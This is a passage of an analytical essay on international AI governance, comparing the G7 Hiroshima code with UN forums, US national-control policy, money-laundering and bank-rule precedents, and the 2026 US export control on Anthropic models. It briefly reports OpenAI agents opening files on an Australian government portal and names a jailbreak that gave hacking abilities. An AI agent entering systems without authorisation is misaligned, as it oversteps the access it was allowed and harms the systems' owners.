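Regional bodies could help by sending one delegation for all their members. The African Union has 55 members, and one good negotiator could serve many governments that cannot afford their own. Letting one region lead on each subject would also reduce the number of meetings. But members have to agree on a joint position first, and a country that loses that argument may have nobody to represent it in the larger forum. Online meetings and travel funding would help without creating this problem, and they would cost the G7 very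 little.

### Forum shopping

Powerful states can also take an issue to whichever forum is most likely to give them what they want, a practice known as forum shopping. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries wanted stronger patent rules, so they moved the subject from a UN agency, where developing countries had the votes, to trade talks, where they could use access to their markets as leverage. This led to the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. Weaker states sometimes do the same. Developing countries pressed for access to medicines at the World Health Organization, and in 2001 they obtained a WTO declaration that patent rules should not stop them from protecting public health.

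The two leading powers prefer different forums for AI. China favours the UN, where governments make the decisions, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight there. The United States planned to press G20 members not to set up new oversight bodies before their December summit in Miami, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026).

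Supporters of a network can reply that it is designed to survive such a blockage. UA.News' *USA odrzuciły francuską inicjatywę G7 ws. bezpieczeństwa AI* (2026) reports that after the US government declined to support a high-level G7 group on frontier AI, France said it would pursue the idea within Europe, using its national institute for AI evaluation and security. But a European group would still need access to American models before release, and most of the companies that could grant it are under US jurisdiction. Having several forums protects against delay much better than against a refusal by the government that hosts the developers.

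### Advice without power

The UN would only advise in this division of tasks, and the G7 could ignore it. Advisory bodies sometimes have influence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change cannot order any country to cut emissions, but its reports have shaped the targets governments negotiate. Those governments had already signed a climate treaty and met every year to discuss it, so they were trying to reach decisions that the reports could inform. There are no comparable treaty talks on frontier AI.

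Kerry and colleagues describe ideas spreading mostly outwards from the G7, and they give no example of an African or South-East Asian objection that changed a G7 text. The UN tier might do little more than record complaints unless the G7 promised to answer objections publicly before it finished a rule.

Turobov and colleagues answer a similar objection, that regional bodies cannot enforce anything. They argue that training and pressure from other governments can achieve more than penalties that exist only on paper. This is plausible for a regulator that lacks the staff to carry out safety checks. OpenAI and Google have plenty of staff, so if they skip a test, training is unlikely to help.

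The case for dividing the work is therefore strongest for problems that vary from place to place, such as language, small businesses and local crime. It is weaker for the most severe risks, where a few governments and companies can still refuse to take part.

### The American case for national control

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). At the New Delhi summit five months later, he explained this position by arguing that people in different countries have different needs, so AI governance "must be local" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He considers international efforts either symbolic or a sacrifice of national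 self-determination.

Kratsios also thinks the focus on safety can do harm. He says governments may use it to justify central control, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. In his view, rules about speculative risks also protect established companies from competitors and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. He compares AI to nuclear power, whose promise he thinks went unrealised for decades.

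Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) quotes the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which supports cooperation among like-minded nations but objects that too many international efforts promote heavy regulation, "vague 'codes of conduct'" and cultural agendas at odds with American values. The plan also says that Chinese companies have influenced some of these efforts.

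Trump repeated this position at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He said that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

There is a good case for national rules, because voters can remove the government that makes them and courts can enforce them. Every rule for developers that carries a fine comes from a national government, a US state or the EU. But the Trump administration has done little to provide national rules. Journal du Net's *Donald Trump rejette toute réglementation mondialiste de l'IA* (2026) expects no federal regulation of AI during Trump's term and says he prefers companies to regulate themselves, as they do under the White House accord. He also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI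 laws in December 2025. If AI must be governed locally, California has at least as good a claim to govern it as the federal government.

### Why the argument also applies to the G7

If AI rules should reflect the needs of a particular people, Japan and Italy have no more right to write them for Americans than the UN General Assembly does. A smaller group is still made up mostly of foreign governments, though it may be faster and more like-minded. The Action Plan's criticism of vague codes of conduct could easily apply to the Hiroshima code.

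The United States has nevertheless supported G7 texts on AI. The Biden administration agreed to the code in 2023, and although the Trump administration could disown that as its predecessor's mistake, it accepted the G7's Paris declaration itself in May 2026. Accepting it is consistent with the administration's position if it objects to outside control, since neither text gives anyone power over an American company. France's proposed group, which Washington declined to support, would by contrast have tested companies' models.

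The administration accepts stronger arrangements when they protect American technology. It leads Pax Silica, a group of states that cooperates on AI supply chains. *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented the group's Declaration on AI Opportunity as an alternative to restrictive regulation. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed another declaration in San Francisco. The signatories will set up working groups and cooperate in enforcing their rules on sensitive technology, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government.

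On the same day, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies headquartered in China from using advanced American chips in data centres in third countries. The rule limits what those data centres may do for their customers, so it is hardly local in Kratsios's sense. In practice, the administration opposes international rules that would restrict American developers and supports ones that restrict their rivals.

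### Harms that cross borders

National rules work badly when the developer is in one country and the victim is in another. When OpenAI's agents opened files on an Australian government portal, Australia could have punished the intrusion under its own law, but it could not have required OpenAI to test the agents first, because the company trains and tests them in the United States. Australia could threaten to ban OpenAI's products, but a ban would not stop an agent working for someone abroad from reaching an Australian website.

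Published model weights cause a similar problem. If a developer in a country with no testing rules releases a model that helps someone make a dangerous virus, strict laws elsewhere will not protect people from the virus.

National control also gives governments a reason to keep their rules weak. Trump warns that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. A strict national rule would do that too, since it would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. An agreement that slowed both would avoid this, though each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. The race is therefore a reason to reject rules that China could ignore, but not all international rules.

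Supporters of national control can argue that governments can cooperate on particular threats without a world regulator. Nextgov reports that Helberg sees possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, although in June 2026 the administration had not decided how. Trump and Xi Jinping have also agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. Such arrangements are useful once something has gone wrong, and governments can join them without giving up any authority. But they give Australia no influence over what a developer does before release, and a poor country outside them may not even get a warning.

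Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the same APEC meeting that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk", according to Daily Sabah. Poorer countries have a further reason to worry, because they depend on technology from states that may restrict it. GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, expects rivalry and trade barriers to make low-income countries more dependent on the leading AI powers. Kratsios offers poorer countries finance, technical volunteers and American systems that they can run domestically. But four months after he made that offer, his government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. A country that builds its hospitals' software on such a model can set its own rules for the hospitals and still lose the model if the American government restricts access.

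## Whether a club's rules govern those outside it

Governments that had no part in writing the Hiroshima code lose little if they can ignore it. Their complaint would be much stronger if they had to follow it anyway. This can happen, since most of the world now follows rules on money laundering and bank capital that small groups of mostly rich states wrote.

### The money-laundering lists

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at its 1989 summit in Paris to stop criminals from moving money through banks. It has about forty members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its forty recommendations. These tell governments, for example, to make banks find out who really owns the companies they serve. The recommendations are not a treaty. The FATF gets non-members to follow them by evaluating countries and publicly listing those that do badly:

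1. Experts from other countries grade a country's laws against each recommendation and visit to judge how well the laws work.
2. Countries with poor results go to a review group. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, one of the two lowest grades on 20 of the 40 recommendations was enough.
3. The country usually has a year to fix the worst problems.
4. If it makes too little progress, the FATF agrees an action plan with its government and adds it to a list of countries "under increased monitoring", known as the grey list.
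5. The government reports regularly on its progress. Once it has finished the plan, a team visits to check, and the FATF takes the country off the list.
6. If a country doesn't cooperate or poses a grave danger, the FATF can put it on the black list and ask all governments to make their banks apply stricter checks or limit business with it. Iran and North Korea have been there for years.

Pakistan, which is not a member of the Financial Action Task Force, was on its grey list from June 2018 to October 2022. To get off the list, the government had to complete 34 actions, and the country passed more than a dozen laws in the process. India, its rival, is a member and took part in the decisions.

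Many banks apply stricter checks to grey-listed countries even though the FATF does not ask them to, because a bank that handles criminal money can face a large fine at home. The EU also puts most grey-listed countries on its own list, and banks in the EU must by law make extra checks on business with them.

Economists disagree about how much listing affects international flows of money. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used machine learning to choose which other differences between countries to control for, and found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP after a grey-listing. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) used records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment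 messages, and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad. But Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro (2017) studied 126 countries from 1996 to 2014 and found no general effect of blacklisting on capital flows.

The large estimate may overstate the effect of listing, since countries are usually listed because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions also put investors off. Some of the lost payments may also have been criminal money, which the list is supposed to deter. Still, governments treat listing as expensive enough to justify changing their laws.

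Outsiders may even follow the rules more closely than the states that wrote them. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in about 180 countries. The FATF's standards require such firms to identify their customers. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure, asked for proper identification far more often than firms in the United States.

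### Bank rules that spread without a list

The Basel Committee's rules on bank capital spread almost as widely, although it has no grey list. In 2004 the Financial Stability Institute, which trains bank supervisors, surveyed 107 jurisdictions outside the Committee and found that 88 intended to adopt the Committee's second set of rules.

*The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), edited by Emily Jones, explains why through eleven case studies. Some politicians wanted to show foreign investors that their banks were sound. Banks that hoped to open branches abroad needed to satisfy the regulators there. Supervisors picked up the rules from foreign colleagues, the IMF and the World Bank. Several governments adopted the rules on paper but enforced them loosely. Ethiopia, which kept foreign banks out, largely ignored the newer rules. The pressure to follow them depended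 on how much a country wanted foreign money.

In 2009 the Committee grew from 13 jurisdictions to 27. The financial crisis had started in its own members' banks, and the G20's leaders had called for the bodies that set financial standards to admit more emerging economies. The Committee works by consensus, but the new members did not have equal influence. In *Emerging Countries and Basel III: Why Is Engagement Still Low?* (2016), Andrew Walter found that they took a limited part in the next round of rule-making. The older members had more specialists and decades of practice. The rules did include some concessions to local conditions. For example, banks in countries with too few safe bonds could meet a liquidity rule in other ways, an option South Africa used.

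Even so, the newcomers at Basel could object to a rule before it was final. Members of the Hiroshima Friends Group cannot do that, so they would have more reason to complain if the code became hard to ignore.

### Four ways an AI code could spread

A government or industry body can copy a code into its own guidance or law. In one documented case outside the G7, Singer found wording in the Chinese industry commitments of 2024 that was identical to wording in the Seoul commitments. But the Chinese drafters left out the promise to hold back a dangerous model. Such copying shows that a code is influential, but also that outsiders can take only the parts they like.

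Technical standards are harder to avoid. Under WTO rules, a government that writes a binding technical regulation should generally base it on the relevant international standard where one exists, so a voluntary standard can end up in the law of a country that did not seek it. Australia adopted ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as a national standard in 2024, and its government aligned its voluntary guidance for businesses with the standard. But dozens of countries, including China and India, take part in SC 42, the committee that produced it. If SC 42 turned a passage of the Hiroshima code into a standard, governments outside the G7 would have the say they lacked when the G7 wrote the code in 2023.

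Large customers can also impose rules through procurement. ChileCompra, Chile's public purchasing agency, has written standard tender terms for AI projects on matters such as privacy, transparency and bias. A supplier that wants the contract has to accept them, although they are Chile's own terms and not the G7's. Private customers may matter more for the Hiroshima code. Infosys, an Indian firm that earns more than half its revenue in North America, has reported to the OECD, and Ema and colleagues found that some participants wrote their reports with business customers in mind. If American banks began to insist on such a report, their Indian suppliers would have to write one. Infosys may have reported because of this kind of pressure, but it may also have done so for publicity.

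Finally, a company may build one product for every market because separate versions cost too much. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect when EU rules are the cause. In 2018 Microsoft gave customers worldwide the main rights in the EU's new data protection law. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe to terms under its American company, so the law did not protect them. A company therefore extends a rule to outsiders only when doing so is cheaper or more attractive than keeping them separate.

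Developers often find it hard to keep separate versions of an AI model for different countries, because they train a model once and sell it everywhere. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Both choices affect a researcher in Nairobi who uses the model. But Anthropic made these choices itself and has not attributed either to the Hiroshima code. The EU code is more likely to cause such worldwide changes, because the AI Act backs it.

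### Eighteen days in June

The most direct way to make outsiders follow a rule is to control something they need, and the United States did this in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before any foreign national, in any country, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a related and more powerful model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

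Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* explains that the company could not apply the restriction selectively on a shared cloud service. It also reports that the order was probably the first export control on particular AI models rather than chips.

The government's reason was disputed. Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and feared it would give Fable's users the hacking abilities of Mythos. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon had found it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replies that the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company accepts that a government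 should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5* reports that officials were also worried about a South Korean telecoms company with access to Mythos, which they believed had ties to China.

Whatever the reason, foreign governments had no part in the decision. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water companies, so they could search their own systems for weaknesses. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told reporters that the episode showed how vulnerable Europe, Canada and others would be if they lost access to advanced models.

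The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to approved organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report that, in return, Anthropic pledged to deal with security risks proactively and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

### What became of the trusted partners

The G7's leaders met in Évian while the models were off. At the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations asked Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about wider access. Diplomats cited in The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* said that "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, might get access despite the ban. The summit ended two days later with a promise of closer coordination on AI, but the scheme was still under discussion, according to The Straits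 Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

The talks do not seem to have produced an agreed G7 scheme, and the end of the ban two weeks later removed the immediate need for one. But the United States went on choosing trusted partners by itself. The 26 June letter used that term for the organisations that could have Mythos back. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* reports that there were more than a hundred, many of them large American companies. Their foreign employees could use the model too, so a Canadian engineer at an approved American firm had access that the Canadian government had not secured for its citizens.

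The phrase also appears in an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, before the ban. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains, the order provides for a voluntary framework with three steps. A developer can ask the government whether an unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model", let officials use it for up to 30 days before other partners get it, and choose those partners with the government. The administration finished the framework in August but has not published it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that companies are keen to join the programme and confused about how it works.

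Membership of the G7 has not secured governments access to American models either, so the other six members are outsiders in this respect too. In September the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It withdrew the request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Two days after that story, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments among the matters that the unpublished framework leaves unclear.

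### When a voluntary text becomes a condition

In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, a think tank, Adam Conner argues that the US framework is voluntary in name only (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). The order of 2 June expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but ten days later the government used an export control to take two models off the market. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval of a full launch. Conner thinks OpenAI could hardly refuse after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

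The think tank opposes the administration, and outsiders cannot check the framework's text. But OpenAI said that it had limited the release at the government's request and did not want this to become normal. The argument is convincing as applied to developers, because a company can decline a voluntary review but has a strong reason to accept if the same government can shut down its product by letter.

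The same method could reach outsiders through the Hiroshima code. The United States could revive the trusted-partners idea and give access only to countries in the Friends Group, and only to companies that report to the OECD. A Thai bank that wanted Mythos to check its software would then have to file a report and keep it up to date. A Thai start-up that builds on American models would have to do the same, and could lose its main product if the OECD delisted it. Thailand could not easily leave the Friends Group, although it had no vote on the code. The code's eleven actions would not have to change. The access condition would supply the penalty that Nordhaus found a club needs, and it would be close enough to compulsion to trouble even someone who thinks only those bound by a rule deserve a say in it.

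Participants would also treat the code differently if access depended on it. A vague answer to the OECD's questionnaire now carries no penalty, but somebody would then have to decide which answers were good enough. The FATF sends assessors to do this, while the OECD does not check the substance of reports. If the US government did the checking, it would in effect decide what "as appropriate" means for companies in other countries.

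The United States already attaches conditions to hardware. Under the November rule from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, a data centre anywhere needs a licence for advanced American chips if it provides a Chinese-headquartered company with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this can apply to chips already installed there if the centre later takes on such a customer. The rule also requires licences for certain shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Thailand is covered despite belonging to the Friends Group. A data centre in Malaysia that ignores the rule risks losing its supply of chips, so it has to investigate its customers to satisfy an American regulator.

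Control over models is probably weaker than control over chips or dollar payments, because models have more substitutes. A bank cut off from the dollar system has few alternatives, while a software firm that loses Fable can download a Chinese model. Threats also encourage people to look for substitutes. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026) argues that the June order strengthened other countries' ambitions for "AI sovereignty" and damaged Washington's plan to export American AI. An access condition would therefore bind outsiders only while American models were well ahead at something they needed, such as finding flaws in a power company's software.

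### What would show that the code binds outsiders

The Hiroshima code would govern outsiders as the FATF's rules do only if someone outside the G7 lost something by ignoring it. It would be good evidence of this if a public buyer rejected an Indian bidder for having no OECD report, a lender charged a Brazilian developer more for the same reason, or a government changed its law to keep its companies' access to a model. Researchers could provide stronger evidence by comparing firms before and after such a rule took effect, as Kida and Paetzold did with countries before and after listing.

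The codes' actual influence on outsiders is much weaker. Chinese companies have borrowed from the Seoul text, Infosys has filed a report, and Singapore's media regulator is helping Japan study how the reporting framework fits with national rules. All of them did so by choice. The known penalties also suggest that the codes do not bind outsiders. The OECD can remove a logo, but DeepSeek, which may not report at all, still distributes its models around the world. No published account of the June ban, or of the terms for ending it, says that access depended on the Hiroshima code.

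The code therefore influences some outsiders but does not yet govern them, so they have only a modest objection to being excluded. That could change quickly, since the Commerce Department cut off access to two models worldwide with just a letter. If a similar letter ever makes following the Hiroshima code a condition of access, governments outside the G7 will have a strong claim to help rewrite it.

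## Whether wider membership makes agreements weaker or slower

If governments outside the G7 helped to rewrite the Hiroshima code, defenders of small forums would expect the new text to be weaker or to take a long time to agree. Political scientists discuss this as a trade-off between breadth, which is the number of states in an agreement, and depth, which is how much the agreement makes those states do that they would not have done anyway.

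### Five states and one rule

Suppose five states are negotiating a rule on testing AI models before release. Its strictness can range from 0, meaning no rule, to 10. The states prefer levels of 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2, and each can veto anything stricter than it prefers.

If all five negotiate together, the last state vetoes everything above 2, so they settle at 2. If the first three negotiate on their own, they settle at 7. Multiplying the agreed level by the number of members gives one rough way to compare the possible groups.

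| Members | Agreed level | Level times members |
|---|---|---|
| First two | 8 | 16 |
| First three | 7 | 21 |
| First four | 4 | 16 |
| All five | 2 | 10 |

The group of three does best. The fourth state would contribute 4 points by joining, but each of the three founders would drop from 7 to 4, so the total would fall by 5.

This arithmetic suits a problem like climate change, where avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide does as much good in one country as in another. It doesn't suit the misuse of AI well, because criminals can go wherever safeguards are weakest, so protection depends on the lowest level anywhere. A club of three at level 7 leaves the other two states at 0, while an agreement among all five raises the lowest level to 2. The broad, shallow agreement may therefore be better for this kind of danger, unless level 2 is too weak to stop anybody, in which case neither agreement helps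 much.

The number of states also matters less than it seems to. Two states that prefer 9 and 2 would settle at 2, while a hundred states that all prefer 7 would settle at 7. Wider membership weakens an agreement only because a larger group is more likely to include a reluctant state with a veto.

### Starting with a core

Defenders of clubs can accept all this and still argue that a few keen states should go first. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this case with a formal model in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). In the model, an organisation that starts with the states most willing to cooperate and gradually admits the others ends up with deeper cooperation than one that admits every state at the start.

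In the example, the first three states agree on level 7. The fourth can no longer bargain for 4 and must either accept 7 or stay out. After a few years it may find 7 acceptable, perhaps because its companies have learned that testing is cheaper than they feared, or because customers now prefer tested models. If loosening the rule requires unanimity, the newcomer cannot lower the level on its own. The fifth state can join later in the same way. The European Union grew roughly like this. Six countries founded its predecessors in the 1950s, and later applicants had to adopt the existing body of law, with a few negotiated exceptions.

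At a founding conference, the fourth state would have got a rule at its preferred level, but by joining late it gets one well above that level. The arrangement that protects the depth of an agreement therefore also deprives latecomers of influence, which is what critics of the Friends Group complain about.

A club can defend that exclusion only if its members have agreed on something demanding enough that admitting more states would weaken it. If the first three states in the example had settled at 2, they would have gained nothing by excluding the other two. The G7 followed the recommended sequence, but it began with a code that has no thresholds and leaves most decisions to companies.

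### Different levels for different members

Michael Gilligan challenged the trade-off in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). He showed that it depends on assuming that all members must adopt the same level. Without that assumption, the first state in the example can take on 9, the second 8, and so on down to 2. The levels add up to 30, more than any group in the table achieves, and no member holds another back. The states still need an agreement, because each accepts its level partly in return for what the others do. The first state might go no further than 5 if it acted alone.

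The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, used this approach and started with few members. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in 1987. Developing countries that used little of the harmful chemicals got ten extra years to phase them out, and richer members later set up a fund to cover these countries' costs. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with states that had not joined. Every UN member eventually joined, and nearly all the chemicals on the original list have been phased out.

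Among the AI texts, the Seoul commitments come closest to Gilligan's condition, since each company sets and publishes its own thresholds. The Hiroshima code also lets each jurisdiction take its own approach, but no government has to state what level it has chosen, so the others cannot tell what they are getting in return.

Allowing different levels does not solve the problem of the weakest safeguards, because in Gilligan's version the fifth state is still at 2 and a criminal can still go there. An agreement on AI would probably need a minimum for everyone on the most dangerous capabilities, with stricter levels for those willing to accept them.

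### Six texts

The theory can be compared with the main texts governments have agreed on since 2023. The two-page declaration from the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England, came out two days after the Hiroshima code. Governments also issued a statement at each of the summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, separate from the promises companies made there. The United States proposed the General Assembly's resolution of March 2024, which had more than 120 co-sponsors, including China.

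| Text | States | Months taken | Specific duties | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | 7 and the EU | A little over 5, from the leaders' instruction | Eleven actions for developers | Company reports through the OECD |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Just under 5, from Britain's announcement of the summit | None; states will identify risks and develop policies | Further summits and a scientific report |
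| UN General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | 193, by consensus | About 3 of negotiation | None for developers; general requests to states | No monitoring |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 and the EU | Under 7, from the Bletchley summit | States will develop proposals on risk thresholds | No thresholds in the Paris statement |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 62, by GIGA's count | Under 9, from the Seoul summit | None | Another summit |
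| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Nearly 90, including some organisations | 12, from the Paris summit | None | Voluntary projects |

Of the six texts in the table, the Hiroshima code has the fewest authors and by far the most duties. This is weaker support for the defenders of clubs than it first appears, because the code is also the only text that addresses companies and so required little of the governments that wrote it. A government that signs a statement about its own conduct may have to change a law or spend money. The G7's declarations about its members' own conduct are about as general as the summit texts.

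A fairer test is to compare texts written for the same audience. Of the two international texts for companies, the Seoul commitments have the wider range of nationalities and the clearer promises. This is only partial evidence against a trade-off between wide membership and strength because, although the commitments had many signatories, just two governments negotiated them with the companies.

The five texts for states fit the trade-off somewhat better. The Seoul ministerial statement had the fewest states and was the only one to include plans for work on thresholds. China joined the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts but did not sign the Seoul statement, although it attended the meeting. This matches the five-state example, in which a group that wants a more exact text loses its most reluctant member.

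The Paris summit fits this pattern less neatly. It attracted participants from over a hundred countries, compared with about thirty at Bletchley, and GIGA notes that the United States and Britain declined to sign although they account for roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI funding. The two governments had opposite concerns. Britain found the statement too shallow, complaining that it lacked practical clarity and did too little on national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech there to warn against excessive regulation.

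The hosts also changed the summits' themes. Bletchley was about safety, Paris was about investment and inclusion as well, and New Delhi concentrated on the benefits of AI for development. During this period, a new US government took office that opposed most international rules. With only five cases, nobody can separate the effect of more members from the effects of a new theme and a new president. One detailed text from a large summit would be enough to change any apparent link between wider membership and weaker agreements.

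The G7 offers a check on whether wider membership is what weakens agreements, since its own membership has not changed since 2023. The OECD launched its revised reporting framework in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' texts from Évian a month later did not mention the Hiroshima process, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. That October the United States declined to join the other six members in a statement on frontier AI. It wanted weaker commitments than before, so the others had to choose between weakening the text and issuing it without the United States.

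### How fast a universal body can work

The General Assembly's resolution took less time than the G7's code, but the two texts are too different for this to show much about speed. The scientific reports on AI are a better comparison, because a small group and a universal body each set out to produce one. At Bletchley in November 2023, the governments present asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on the safety of advanced AI. An interim version appeared six months later and the full report in January 2025. The UN's members agreed to create a scientific panel in September 2024, in a wider text on technology called the Global Digital Compact. They took another eleven months to settle the panel's terms of reference and appointed its members in February 2026. The panel, with Bengio as one of its two chairs, published a preliminary report in July 2026, about 21 months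 after the decision to create it.

The universal body took more than three times as long to produce a first report, and it spent most of that time deciding how to choose the experts. The delay is the strongest evidence in the AI record that wider membership slows the work. The process also brought wide representation, since the panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions and the selection covered 140 countries.

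Universal bodies can move quickly when governments are frightened. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until after Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention requiring states to immediately notify others of any nuclear accident that could affect them. The convention is legally binding and more exact than anything governments have agreed on for AI incidents. The negotiators had a narrow task, and hardly any government wanted to defend the right to keep such an accident secret.

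### What the UN panel produced, and who opposed it

In August 2025, the General Assembly set up the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution, without a vote. But it appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

This measure could not have passed in a forum where each state has a veto. The General Assembly can decide by majority, so one reluctant member does not limit how strong an agreement can be. But the Assembly could outvote the United States only because the panel has no power over the country. A vote of 117 to 2 to inspect American laboratories would have achieved nothing unless the US government let the inspectors in.

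The panel's report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, the environment and human rights. The panel estimates that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. It also warns that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. Chatham House reports that the panel identifies more than forty types of governance instrument worldwide and finds that most arrangements are voluntary and operate at company level.

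The report contains no policy recommendations. According to Tanner and colleagues, the chairs left them out to avoid politicising the evidence. This probably helps the panel survive American opposition, and it gives Chinese, American and African experts something they can all sign. But a minister who reads that control methods are lagging does not learn whether the panel thinks companies should slow down. The panel also plans a shorter paper on how well governance instruments work. If the panel finds data on what companies did before and after they accepted a code, that paper could fill the largest gap in the evidence about the Hiroshima code.

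### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international forum on AI to include all 193 UN members alongside companies, academics and civil society. El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Six months of consultations beforehand had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions.

In those submissions, governments were the only group to put help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This fits the five-state example poorly, because the five states disagree about a single number, whereas many governments in Geneva wanted something else altogether, such as computing power or trained staff.

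Wider membership can make agreement harder, because there is more to negotiate, but it can also make agreement possible. A state that would accept only level 2 on safety might accept level 5 if richer members paid for testing laboratories and gave its researchers access to computers. The ozone fund worked this way. The G7 has less scope for such a bargain, because its members already have most of what poorer countries would ask for, and those countries are not members.

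No one struck such a bargain in Geneva. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The session's main proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. Costa Rica suggested a modest first goal for 2027. Chatham House describes it as common terms, comparable risk categories, incident reports that different systems can exchange, and ways to test models in several languages.

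This list would not restrain any developer, but parts of it would be useful. If Brazil and Japan classify an agent's unauthorised entry into a database as the same type of incident, their regulators can compare cases and notice that one model has caused several. The Hiroshima code does not define an incident. On multilingual testing, a proposal from a universal forum has gone further than the club's text.

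Two weeks after the Geneva event, experts disagreed about it at a meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which Brookings helps to run. Several saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear. Tanner and colleagues, who summarised the forum's meeting without naming the speakers, also report doubts that the UN could achieve much of substance unless the United States and China cooperated on particular problems.

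The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, at the same time as a review of the Global Digital Compact. It has no mandate to meet after that, while the panel's mandate runs for three years. The UN will also have a new secretary-general by then, who could neglect the Dialogue but could not abolish it alone. With one session on principles and another ten months later, governments would have little time to negotiate a detailed code, even if they all wanted one.

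### China and the limits of both forums

The G7's rules do not reach Chinese developers, while the UN, which includes China, has so far set no detailed duties for developers in any country.

Talks between the United States and China might avoid both problems. Only two governments would have to agree, and together they have about nine-tenths of the computing power that the UN panel counted. The two countries also account for about 21 per cent of the world's people, twice the G7's share, although China's government does not answer to voters.

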